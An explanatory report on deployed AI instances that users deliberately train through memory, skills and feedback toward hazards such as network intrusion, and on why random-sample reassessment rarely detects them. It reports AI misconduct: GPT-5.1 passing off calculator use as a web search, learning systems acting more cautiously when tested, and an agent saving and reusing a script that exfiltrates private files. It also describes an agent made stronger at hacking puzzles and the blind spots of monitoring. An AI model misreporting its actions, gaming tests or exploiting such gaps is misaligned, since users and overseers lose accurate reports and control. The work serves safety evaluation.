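# Deliberately cultivated AI instances and the limits of random-sample reassessment

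## What is a cultivated AI instance, and what is random-sample reassessment?

A cultivated AI instance is a deployed copy of an AI system whose user has deliberately given it memory, saved procedures or feedback to make it better at a hazardous task, such as breaking into computer networks. Random-sample reassessment is a way to check AI systems after release. A tester randomly selects some of the copies in use, repeats the capability tests that the system went through before release, and uses the results to infer the capabilities of all the copies. Both ideas are relevant because many AI products, which used to behave the same way for every customer, now keep what they learn from each one, so the copies become different from one another.

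Suppose a company sells the same coding assistant to two people. One is an accountant who uses it to tidy spreadsheets. After six months, her assistant has notes on her file formats and her dislike of long answers. The other person spends those six months on network intrusion. He corrects the assistant when it goes wrong, has it keep notes on what worked, and saves the procedures he wants to use again. Both assistants still use the same model with the same weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model responds). They differ in their *adapted state*, which is everything stored in an instance that makes it behave differently from the system as released. A tester who examined the product before the sale has not examined either assistant in its current state.

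No published study appears to have sampled real instances to look for ones like the second man's. Claims about them rest on sampling arithmetic, laboratory experiments with agents that learn, and documented misuse, each of which supports a different part of the case.

### Why one test used to hold for every user

Fazl Barez's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the standard process as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The process depends on the freezing. When a government institute tests a frozen model for dangerous capabilities, it tests the same model that customers will use, so the result stays valid until the developer releases a new version.

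A frozen model gives the same probability distribution of outputs for the same input, no matter when it is sent or who sends it. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) call these two properties temporal invariance and user invariance in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. Two people can still get different answers to the same question from identical systems, because a model picks its words partly by chance. These properties never guaranteed that testers had asked good questions, and a patient expert may draw more out of a frozen model than they did. But the testers had tested the same model, so with more effort they could have found what the expert found.

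Barez argues that evaluations of a learning system expire. He imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware and has limited ability to help with known vulnerabilities. Over the next half year, some of its users are security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for good reasons, and CodeBot becomes more knowledgeable about exploitation. Its refusals may also weaken, because a system that learns from user satisfaction learns to say yes more often, and it may come to behave more cautiously in situations that resemble a test. The report on its capabilities has gone out of date without anyone attacking the system, which Barez likens to a half-life. Continuous testing doesn't easily solve the problem, in his view, because a system that learns from everything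 also learns from its tests.

Barez's argument is conceptual. CodeBot is a thought experiment, and he does not measure how quickly real evaluations become outdated. In January 2026, he also thought that continual learning at scale was still some way off for frontier models, though whether that is right depends a good deal on what counts as learning.

### The levels of learning, and which are in products

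Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a learning system by its internal state after turn $t$ of session $s$, written $z_{s,t}$. A turn is one exchange, and a session is a series of turns that share a context window, the text available to the model. The state changes with the input the system receives ($x_{s,t}$), the output it produces ($y_{s,t}$) and the feedback it gets from its surroundings ($r_{s,t}$), such as a user's correction. The response to a new input $x$ is drawn from the distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a frozen system, $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$ at all times, so this distribution depends only on $x$. The accountant's assistant and the intruder's started at the same $z_{0,0}$ and diverged because their histories of input and feedback differed.

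Their levels of learning differ in which part of the state changes.

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change to last | What release tests generally assume |
| In-context | The text of the current session | Until the session ends | Ordinary in chat products and agents |
| Storage-based | An external store that the system writes to and reads from, while the weights stay fixed | Across sessions | In products, as memory and skills |
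| Parameter-based | The weights, or the architecture of the agent | Across sessions | In at least one product for all users together; separately for each user in research |

Storage-based learning is the level that matters most for the two customers, and it is already common. ChatGPT has had a memory since April 2024, when it mostly saved what users told it to remember. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process has curated memories from past chats since 2025, and the 2026 version synthesizes them from many conversations and shows the user a summary to read and correct. ChatGPT also has skills, which OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* describes as reusable workflows that can contain instructions, examples and code. ChatGPT can load a skill unprompted when it looks useful. Eligible business, enterprise, healthcare and education customers can write and upload skills and share them with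 colleagues.

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes two stores of memory. One is a file of standing instructions that the user writes. The other, "auto memory", holds notes that the agent writes for itself, including corrections the user gives and approaches the user confirms. Auto memory is on by default in local sessions. Anthropic's service for developers who build their own agents offers a scheduled process, also called "dreaming", which *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced as a research preview in May. The process searches past sessions for recurring mistakes and for workflows that agents converge on, then reorganises the memory accordingly.

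Learning in the weights is also used in a product, but in a form that largely preserves user invariance. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how the company Cursor updates its coding model Composer. They turn users' reactions into a reward signal, adjust the weights, run the new version through their evaluation suites and deploy it, as often as every five hours. A test result for such a model soon goes out of date. But because the learning is pooled, individual users don't train their own models, and a developer could in principle add hazard tests to the checks that each new version already goes through. The checks Cursor describes look for regressions in quality. So far, the company is only exploring versions tailored to particular organisations.

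Separate weights for each user are still at the research stage. *WASP* (2026) gives each user an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a shared frozen model, and keeps updating it from that user's history. *CLaaS* (2026) collects an agent's experience in live use and reloads an updated adapter while the agent is running. *LOCAL* (2026) moves this kind of training onto the user's device.

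An agent can become much more competent by using stored text while its weights stay fixed. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights stored short written lessons after each task and retrieved them later. When the only feedback was whether an answer was correct, its success rate was 1.6 times that of a baseline that retrieved from a static document store. When it also received corrections after each task, its success rate was 2.6 times the baseline's, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared learning in context with learning in weights on four benchmarks. Learning in context gave the largest gain of any single method, though adding weight updates improved the average further. These experiments were about making agents more useful, and they leave open whether competence grows as readily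 at hazardous tasks.

Barez excludes memory and document retrieval from continual learning because they leave the model's weights unchanged, while Pacchiardi and colleagues count them as a level of their own. Barez also co-wrote that later paper, so this is more a difference of purpose than a disagreement. The distinction matters to him because someone can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. That is a good reason for the exclusion if the question is how to undo the damage, but it has little bearing on whether last year's test still describes this year's instance. For that question, a file that lets an agent do something new is as much a change as an altered weight. Under the broader definition, the conditions that make evaluations expire already exist.

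The distinction affects how hard reassessment will be. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* separates updates that are bounded and legible from those that are unbounded and inscrutable, and describes the second kind as much more dangerous. A tester can read, copy or remove a text file. A tester with access to an adapter can copy it too, but can't read it.

### What counts as cultivation

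Cultivation means deliberately giving an AI instance memory, skills or feedback to make it more competent at a chosen hazardous task. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish only between unintended divergence through benign use and "adversarial manipulation", which covers every kind of deliberate steering. A finer distinction is more useful for reassessment, because three related problems call for different remedies.

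Drift through ordinary use can produce the same result as cultivation. An assistant that has helped an honest security researcher for a year may hold much the same notes as the intruder's, and a tester who saw only the two sets of notes might be unable to tell which was which. Unlike cultivation, drift probably appears in many instances at once, because it comes from common kinds of work. The owners of those instances also have no particular reason to hide it.

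In poisoning, an outsider plants material in somebody else's instance, so the user is the victim and would presumably welcome an inspection. Product safeguards reflect this. OpenAI scans skills on upload, blocks some that appear risky and warns users about skills from outside sources. Claude Code asks for approval before it loads certain outside files into a shared project, which Anthropic says is to protect the user from files that other people have contributed. It generally treats the user's own personal files as more trusted, which is sensible when the user is the one who needs protecting. In cultivation the user is the source of the problem, so a safeguard that only asks for the user's permission does nothing, though a scan for dangerous content may still help.

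A one-off jailbreak gets a system to do something it could already do but would normally refuse. It is a form of in-context learning, and its effects end with the session. Developers can estimate how much capability a successful jailbreak could unlock because they test versions of the model without refusal training. Cultivation is harder to allow for because it may make an instance more capable than those tests indicate.

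The definition also excludes deliberate fine-tuning, where a user trains a model on a dataset in one go. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count it as continual learning because it is a single act. Fine-tuning also gives the provider a better chance to intervene, because the whole dataset passes through the filters together, while a learning agent's material can arrive over months.

The comparison with jailbreaks depends on a distinction between competence and willingness. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish capabilities, what a system can do, from propensities, what it tends to do. A stored file may raise either. A saved procedure that shortens a difficult job adds competence, while a note describing the user as a licensed professional may only make refusals rarer. The two look alike from outside because in both cases the instance now completes a task that the released system did not. One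 way to tell them apart would be to take a version of the model that has no refusal training and compare its performance with and without the files. Any remaining improvement must be competence. An ordinary test can also underestimate competence, when an instance refuses to do something for the tester that it would do for its owner.

Besides abilities and tendencies, a cultivator can store factual knowledge (a password, for example) and affordances, meaning the tools and permissions available to the instance. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that both shape behaviour in particular situations and that neither reduces to a general trait. A cultivated instance could therefore look unremarkable on broad measures of ability and still be far better than the released system at one job.

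Some cultivated instances will add nothing, because the know-how they store was typed in by a user who already had it. The case that an instance adds something is stronger where the agent wrote the notes itself after trial and error, and stronger still where one expert's store can be given to people who lack the expertise.

### How random-sample reassessment would work

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the ideal of testing every instance after every change infeasible for systems that adapt often and separately for each user. They propose using test sandboxes and forecasts instead. Auditors in most other fields would compromise by testing a random sample, which takes less work. Applied to AI instances, random sampling would have five steps.

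1. **List the instances.** The list is the sampling frame, and whatever is missing from it can never enter the sample. Making one is harder than it sounds. Claude Code keeps its auto memory on the user's own machine, with a separate store for each project, so Anthropic may know the account without holding the notes. One person can have several instances, and a whole office may share one store.

2. **Draw.** The tester picks instances by chance, each with a known probability of selection. No hunch about who looks suspicious enters into it, and that is what allows the results to stand for the rest.

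3. **Copy the state.** Working on a copy keeps the test from becoming part of the instance's experience, which was Barez's worry about continuous evaluation. Some products would make this easy. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files that developers can export, with a log of every change and the option of going back to an earlier version. A copy of the memory alone may understate what the instance can do if its tools and permissions stay behind. Copying also means reading customers' private files, so a provider would need a legal basis for it.

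4. **Test.** The tester runs the hazardous-capability tests with learning switched off, so that the thing under measurement holds still. The tests have to cover the task that somebody has cultivated. An instance built up for network intrusion may score like any other on questions about chemistry.

5. **Infer.** If 3 instances out of 1,000 exceed the danger threshold, the tester estimates that about 0.3% of all instances do, give or take the sampling error, as of the day of the copying. The states keep moving, so the exercise needs repeating.

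The last step estimates what share of instances have changed. This is useful for measuring how far the ordinary instance has drifted since release, but much less useful for finding the intruder's assistant. Unless the sample happens to include it, the result sets only an upper limit on how common such instances are. OpenAI counts ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions. If a hundred million people had one instance each, a finding of "at most one in a thousand" could still leave a hundred thousand cultivated instances.

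## How likely is a random sample to find a cultivated instance?

If a service has 1,000,000 instances and 10 of them are cultivated, a tester who draws 3,000 at random has about a 3% chance of finding at least one of the ten. For a 95% chance, the tester would have to draw about 259,000, more than a quarter of the service. Both figures assume that the test detects every cultivated instance in the sample.

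### The detection formulas

Let $p$ be the prevalence, the share of instances that are cultivated, and $n$ the number of draws. One draw misses with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ draws miss with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of drawing at least one cultivated instance is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.00001$ and $n = 3000$, the chance that a random sample includes at least one cultivated instance is $1 - 0.99999^{3000}$, or about 0.0296. When $np$ is small, this chance is close to $np$, so doubling a small sample roughly doubles it.

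This formula treats the draws as if the tester put each instance back before taking the next. A real tester wouldn't test the same instance twice. With $N$ instances in all, $d$ of them cultivated, the exact form for sampling without replacement is

$$P = 1-\frac{\binom{N-d}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} \approx 1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^d.$$

The approximation on the right is easier to reason with. Each cultivated instance has probability $n/N$ of landing in the sample, and the tester sees none only if all $d$ are left out. Animal-health assessors use the exact form to calculate the chance of detecting an infection in a flock, as in *Assessment of the control measures of the category A diseases*, on Newcastle disease in poultry. The two formulas agree for a sample of 3,000 but differ for large samples. To reach 95%, the first requires about 300,000 draws and the second 259,000, because the second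 accounts for the pool shrinking as the tester works through it.

Finding all ten cultivated instances takes a much larger sample than finding one. A tester who samples 259,000 instances should expect to draw two or three of the ten, and would need about 995,000 draws for a 95% chance of drawing them all.

Then there is the test. Its sensitivity, $Se$, is the probability of a positive result on an instance that is in fact cultivated. Veterinary epidemiologists have worked on this problem for four decades, because countries that trade in cattle want to show that their herds are free of a disease without testing every animal. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, give the formula in standard use:

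$$P = 1-(1-p \cdot Se)^n.$$

A draw now counts only if it selects a cultivated instance and the test comes out positive. If the test detects half of the cultivated instances it is used on, the tester's chance of finding one falls from 3% to about 1.5%.

| Instances tested, of 1,000,000 | Cultivated instances expected in the sample | Chance of finding at least one, perfect test | Same, sensitivity of one half |
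|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.03 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.3 | 26% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 65% | 40% |
| 259,000 | 2.6 | 95% | 75% |
| 518,000 | 5.2 | 99.9% | 95% |

If the test had a sensitivity of one quarter, a tester who checked all one million instances would still have a more than 5% chance of missing all ten cultivated ones.

The figure of ten in a million is hypothetical, because nobody has measured the real prevalence. If it were 1,000 in a million, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one cultivated instance. The case against random sampling therefore holds only if cultivation is rare. This is an assumption, though it seems likely because deliberate cultivation takes time and a particular aim.

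### What a clean result rules out

If a tester examines $n$ instances and finds nothing, the 95% upper confidence limit on the prevalence $p$ is the value at which the chance of a clean result, $(1-p)^n$, equals 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that limit is about $3/n$, or 0.1% for a sample of 3,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a death, and said it works for any series of more than 30 patients.

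If 3,000 sampled instances all test clean, the upper limit on the share of cultivated instances is 0.1%. In the service with a million instances, that means up to 1,000 cultivated ones, a hundred times the actual number. In a service with 1.2 billion accounts and one instance per account, it means up to 1.2 million. The percentage doesn't depend on the size of the service, so the same clean sample is less reassuring as the customer base grows. If the test detects only half of cultivated instances, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

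None of these limits is an estimate, so the calculation is not evidence that 1.2 million people are cultivating AI instances. Limits are also mistaken for estimates in drug regulation. Regulators' guidance applies the rule of three to side effects found only after a drug goes on sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the resulting labels can make these effects look more common than they are.

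*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* extends the objection, arguing that a cautious upper limit can backfire when it is used in a later decision, and that analysts do better to state their prior beliefs and update them with the data. If the tester thought, before running the 3,000 tests, that ten cultivated instances and none were equally likely, a clean sample would barely change that view. Such a sample is 97% likely if there are ten and certain if there are none, so the probability of ten falls only from 50% to 49.2%. If the alternative to none had been 1,000 cultivated instances, the same sample would have lowered its probability from 50% to about 5%. The tests are therefore good evidence against widespread cultivation but almost no evidence about a handful of cases.

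Veterinarians avoid part of this problem by fixing a *design prevalence* before they sample. Meletis and colleagues explain this as a level chosen so that the infection, if present at all, would be at least that common. A large enough sample with no infections then supports a claim that the population is free of infection. This works for a contagious disease because it seldom stays in one animal for long. A cultivated adapted state doesn't spread to other accounts by itself, so there may be only one such instance. The realistic design prevalence is then one in a million, and a tester must examine 950,000 instances to have a 95% chance of finding that one.

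### Failures that a larger sample does not cure

With enough time and money, a tester could overcome the problems described so far and reach certainty by testing more instances. Three further problems remain however large the sample is. According to Meletis and colleagues, the standard calculation assumes that the test separates infected from healthy animals perfectly, that all animals are equally likely to be infected, and that all are equally likely to be tested. They add that these assumptions usually fail even for cattle.

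**Instances outside the sampling frame.** An agent that keeps its notes on the user's own computer may appear on a provider's list as an empty account. A self-hosted model, which a user downloads and runs on private hardware, isn't on any provider's list. If six of the ten cultivated instances are of these kinds, testing every listed instance will find at most four, and the rule of three gives an upper limit on prevalence only among listed instances.

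The closest published work to random-sample reassessment had large gaps in its sample. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each conversation off at a randomly chosen user message, had a model that was about to be released write the next reply, and counted how often the model misbehaved. Their main sample excluded users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve models, temporary chats, employees, Enterprise users, API customers, users of the coding agent Codex, and conversations with files attached. They had privacy and engineering reasons for these exclusions, and they state that their rates best represent the remaining conversations. The same exclusions would be a serious problem in a search for cultivated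 instances, because people who build agents with tools and stored procedures often do so through the API or a coding agent.

There is little reason to think that cultivated instances are missing from the sample at random. Someone with a hazardous project has more reason to prefer private storage than someone doing ordinary work, and some will have chosen it for convenience anyway. A statistician can use weighting to correct for an under-represented group, but only if the sample includes some of its members.

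Suppose ten users each cultivate an instance at some point in the year and keep it for one month. On the day of an annual reassessment, fewer than one of the ten will exist on average, so the chance of finding one with a sample of 3,000 falls from 3% to about 0.25%. Even testing every instance that day would miss those that no longer existed or had not yet been cultivated.

More frequent testing helps. Twelve monthly samples of 3,000 bring the chance of finding a cultivated instance back to about 3% if it lasts a month, and to about 30% if it lasts all year. Herd surveillance is similar, in that an infection can go unnoticed for longer when tests are further apart. Meletis and colleagues describe models that carry earlier clean results forward while allowing for the chance that an infection has been introduced since. Whoever uses such a model has to supply that chance, though, and they consider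 it almost impossible to estimate from data when introductions are rare. For cultivation, there are no data at all.

A general battery of questions may never call up a cultivated instance's saved skill, in which case the instance scores like the system as released. Sensitivity in the formula is then near zero, and even a large $n$ leaves detection unlikely.

Whether repeating a test helps depends on why its sensitivity is low. If a test catches half of cultivated instances because agents perform unevenly from one attempt to the next, a second run on the same instance raises the figure to three quarters. If it catches half because it covers only half of the hazards that people cultivate for, running it ten times still catches only half. The formula gives 1.5% for a single pass in either case, so a tester can't use it to determine which situation applies.

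Nobody has published the sensitivity of any capability test for cultivation in real use, because measuring it would require a set of instances known to be cultivated. Epidemiologists face a milder form of this problem when they ask experts to guess the sensitivity of a surveillance programme. Meletis and colleagues point out that if the programme later misses an infection, the miss is compatible with any guess below 100%. The one-half in the table above is the same kind of guess.

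### Can the tail of a sample reveal what lies beyond it?

Even when every instance in a sample fails a hazardous task, some may come closer to succeeding than others, and these near misses suggest how bad the worst case in a larger group might be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a forecasting method for queries to a model.

The method's basic quantity is the *elicitation probability* of a query, the probability that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that gets a refusal nearly every time may still have an elicitation probability of one in ten thousand, but an ordinary pass-or-fail test records it as safe. The method has four steps.

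1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p_i$ of each query in the sample, by asking repeatedly or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to its words.
2. Convert each into a score, $\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$, which spreads out the tiny probabilities so that they can be compared.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$.
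4. Extend the line. The score at which $S$ equals one in 100,000 is the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries.

Step 3 relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample behave. For a broad class of distributions, the far tail approaches a standard shape, whatever the middle looks like. In one common case, that shape is a straight line on this scale.

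Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They generated 100,000 queries for a substance, fitted the line on samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared the forecast with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, this rose to 86%. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts are rough, but they were made from samples in which the worst behaviour had not yet appeared.

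Nobody seems to have tried this on instances rather than queries. A tester could give each of the 3,000 sampled instances a graded score, such as its probability of completing a hazardous task, then fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the highest score among a million instances. A million is about 333 times the sample size, which is within the thousandfold range that Jones and colleagues explored. The method might work rather well for instances that have drifted through ordinary use, because the sample would contain many that had drifted by different amounts, and the most drifted would differ from the rest only in degree.

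Jones and colleagues assume that queries at deployment come from the same distribution as those in the sample, and cultivated instances break that assumption. They studied adversaries who don't adapt to the model, and they acknowledge that real ones may. In the million-instance example, 97 samples in 100 contain no cultivated instance, so the ten highest scores all come from ordinary users. A line fitted to those scores forecasts the most capable of a million *ordinary* instances. When someone has spent months pushing an instance towards one task, its score comes from a different process, and the ten ordinary scores carry no information about how high it could be. In the other three samples, the tester already has a cultivated instance and hardly needs the forecast.

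Later studies extend the method but still assume that deployment resembles the sample. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) split 7,725 queries (309 originals with 25 paraphrases each) into 30% for evaluation and 70% to represent deployment, and found that the evaluation set reliably predicted the worst of the deployment set. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecast to agents, training them so that their results on a few tasks predict their worst result on many. It randomly splits its training tasks into a small set for fitting and a large one that simulates deployment. A random split ensures that the simulated deployment resembles the sample, but real deployment may not resemble it when some users are deliberately working towards a hazard.

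Jones and colleagues suggest running the forecast continuously on live traffic, which would make it less vulnerable to changes in use. This would address gradual change across a population well, but it would cover a cultivated instance only if the monitored traffic included one.

### Sampling by account or by usage

Williams and colleagues sampled from user messages, so on any draw a person who sent 2,000 messages a month was twenty times as likely to be selected as one who sent 100. Sampling from a list of accounts would have given both the same chance.

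Whether drawing by account or by usage is better for finding cultivation depends on how much cultivators use their instances. If the ten send twenty times as many messages as the average user, they account for about one message in 5,000. A sample of 3,000 messages then has a 45% chance of including at least one of theirs, compared with 3% when drawing by account. If they use their instances a tenth as much as average, the chance falls to 0.3%. Building up an instance through feedback presumably takes a lot of use, which favours drawing by usage while the work is going on. Afterwards the instance may sit idle for weeks, which would favour drawing by account.

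The 45% figure also assumes that the tester traces the message to the instance behind it and tests the whole adapted state. If the tester reads only the message, and one in twenty of the cultivators' messages concerns the hazardous task, the chance of seeing such a message falls back to 3%. Williams and colleagues could not have traced a message to its instance, because their process removed the details linking conversations to accounts before anyone evaluated them. Their method also regenerates only a single reply, and they note that it may not fully reproduce the state of the tools or the way user and model adapt to each other over many turns. It was designed to measure how a new model behaves in ordinary conversations, not what one customer's instance can do.

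Even large samples of messages are unlikely to catch very rare events. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same research, puts the detection floor at about one in 200,000 messages. If the ten cultivators sent messages at the average rate and one in twenty of their messages concerned the hazard, those would be one in two million of the total, a tenth of that floor. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a run of a million samples would probably miss. By the formula above, the run would have just under a 10% chance of catching it. OpenAI concludes that adversarial testing and targeted analysis of rare risks are still necessary. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites the same limitation as a reason to develop other methods for rare behaviour.

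Drawing messages creates one more trap, which is to count them as if they were instances. Ten conversations from one account all draw on the same stored memory, so they say little more about that memory than one conversation would. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the correction that epidemiologists apply to cows from the same herd, the design effect:

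$$D = 1+(b-1)\rho.$$

Here $b$ is the number of units drawn from each group, and $\rho$ measures how alike the members of a group are, from 0 (no more alike than members of different groups) to 1 (identical). The sample is equivalent to $n/D$ independent draws. For ten conversations that share one store, $\rho$ is close to 1 for the store's content, so $D$ is close to 10. A report of 3,000 clean conversations from 300 accounts then amounts to 300 clean instances, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% instead of 0.1%.

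### What random samples do well

Random samples are very good at measuring common things but weak at finding rare ones. In one of Stevenson's worked examples, brucellosis, an infectious disease of cattle, has an expected prevalence of 15%. To be 95% confident of an estimate within 3 percentage points of the truth, a vet needs to sample 545 animals, even if the population is a million. If only ten animals in that million were infected, the vet would need to sample roughly 900,000 to get the same relative precision, by the same formula.

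Ordinary drift resembles brucellosis in this respect. If 15% of instances have become noticeably better at finding software vulnerabilities since release, a sample of 3,000 will usually put the figure between about 14% and 16%. If the sampling frame is sound, the estimate is unbiased, so repeated samples would scatter around the true value without skewing towards cases that somebody already suspected. A regulator has no better way to check whether last year's safety report still describes the typical instance.

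Suspicion-led samples are poor at predicting how rates of misbehaviour will change. Williams and colleagues compared their random conversations with OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts, which are real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In the categories where both samples were available and the rate of misbehaviour changed by at least half after a release, the random sample predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time and the challenging prompts 54%. OpenAI reports that predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The random conversations also revealed a misbehaviour that nobody had written a test for. An automated search of the simulated replies would have caught GPT-5.1 using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a web search.

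For GPT-5.4, where many rates had hardly changed, the forecasts did only about as well overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same. The forecast for the calculator trick was far too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 against an actual 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering could reduce.

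A sample of one is also enough for one kind of adaptation. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that learning through storage or through weights can happen separately for each user or centrally, in a single model that serves everybody. Cursor, for example, retrains the coding model Composer centrally, on pooled feedback. If a group of users steered such a model towards a hazardous skill, deliberately or by accident, every copy would carry the change. Prevalence would be 100%, so the tester could take any copy, and the sampling frame and the random draw would no longer matter. The test would still have to cover the right hazard, and somebody would have to repeat it after each update.

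Skills that people pass around fall between the private store and the shared model, and each copy raises the prevalence. If a cultivated skill stays with its maker, on one instance out of a million on the tester's list, 3,000 random draws have a 0.3% chance of finding it. If a thousand instances on the list have a copy, the chance is 95%.

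## How much hazardous competence can a user build up through memory, skills and feedback?

Random sampling can miss a cultivated instance, but this matters only to the extent that cultivation makes the instance perform better than the released system. If it performs no better, missing it does little harm, because the tests before release have already measured what it can do.

Added competence matters most, because developers can already account for added willingness by testing versions without refusal training. But most researchers who give learning agents harmful tasks measure willingness, or a mixture of willingness and competence, and most who measure competence use harmless tasks.

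### What eight GPU hours added to a hacking agent

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how far somebody could improve a hacking agent on a small budget and without outside help. They chose hacking partly because success is easy to recognise, since a successful attack yields the protected data. An agent that can tell whether it succeeded can learn from its own attempts. This may not carry over to other hazards, such as those in biology, where finding out whether a procedure works can take weeks in a laboratory.

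The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open model from 2024. Its tasks came from InterCode CTF, a set of 100 puzzles from a competition for high-school students, in which the solver must find a hidden string, for example by breaking a cipher. Wei and colleagues removed 10 faulty puzzles and split the other 90 into two sets balanced for difficulty, with 54 for development and 36 for the final test. The unimproved agent solved 58% of the test puzzles on a single attempt. The best method raised that to above 80%, a relative gain of more than 40%, using 8 GPU hours (eight hours on one data-centre processor) that cost less than $36.

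They tried five methods, which differ in what they leave behind for the next task.

| What the adversary changes | What carries over to a new task | Average failures among the 36 test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts at each puzzle | Nothing | 15.1 with one attempt, 7.0 with ten |
| Number of rounds within an attempt | Nothing | 18.7 with 10 rounds, 15.1 with 30 |
| Notes on a puzzle, which the agent rewrites after each failure | Nothing | 16.2 with one attempt, 6.7 with ten |
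| Workflow: the sequence of planning, reasoning and tool use | The new workflow | 16.2 before, 13.2 after two revisions |
| Weights, trained on the agent's own successes | The new weights | 16.2 before, 16.8 after five passes over the data |

Most of the 40% comes from making more attempts. Wei and colleagues score repeated attempts with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If $c$ out of $k_0$ trial runs on a puzzle were successful, they estimate it as

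$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{k_0-c}{k}}{\binom{k_0}{k}},$$

averaged over all puzzles. This is the formula for sampling without replacement again, with successful runs in place of cultivated instances. Ten plain attempts, with nothing stored between them, already bring the success rate to about 81%. Anyone with the released system can do that, and testers partly allow for it. According to Wei and colleagues, the pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini and of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet counted between 10 and 30 attempts.

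The agent's memory starts empty on every attempt, except for notes that carry lessons between attempts at the same puzzle. The notes added little to plain repetition. After ten attempts the agent failed 6.7 puzzles with notes and 7.0 without, and the gap was never as large as one puzzle. Wei and colleagues still rate the notes as the riskiest of the five methods, because they cost almost nothing and help the agent find solutions in fewer attempts. But the experiment doesn't test a store of experience that someone builds up over months and applies to new targets.

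The new workflow is a better guide to cultivation, because the agent developed it on 54 puzzles and then used it on 36 others. It solved about three more of them, a relative gain of 15%. Seven further revisions brought no more improvement. The evidence on weights is contradictory. Wei and colleagues report that a model trained for five passes on 33 of its own successful runs beat the original on the test puzzles, but their count of failures per run shows no improvement. (Training of this kind is close to the malicious fine-tuning that a developer might carry out as a worst-case test.)

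On harder puzzles, extra rounds made almost no difference. When Wei and colleagues tripled the rounds from 10 to 30, the agent's score rose from about 5 to about 7 of the 200 puzzles in NYU CTF, a set from a university competition. On Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from professional-level and other open competitions, it rose from 2 to 2.5. The agent solved so few of these puzzles that it had few successes to learn from.

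Real targets may also allow only one attempt. A login page that locks the account after several failures can't be reset like a puzzle, so repeated attempts and rewritten notes are of little use against it. Wei and colleagues conclude that an attacker would then have to improve the agent beforehand, on other material, which takes more computing. Cultivation is one way to prepare an agent like this, so it could matter most where repeated attempts and rewritten notes fail.

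This study measures competence, and its failure categories include running out of rounds, repeating the same command and submitting wrong answers, but not refusal. The 40% figure comes from one 2024 model, and a frontier model of 2026 could gain less or more. It would probably solve most of the school-level puzzles unaided, which leaves little room for improvement, but it would also occasionally succeed on the hard sets, which would give it successes to learn from.

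### Skills that preserve a harmful procedure

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested lasting memory directly in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard. Many tasks later, in a new session, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent sends the files out again. Mao and colleagues call this *skill misevolution*.

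A harmful procedure carries over to a later task only if the agent writes it into a skill, retrieves that skill during the later task, and follows it. Mao and colleagues record each step separately. Every task starts in a fresh software container with a new conversation, and only the skill library survives, so any lasting change in behaviour must come through the library.

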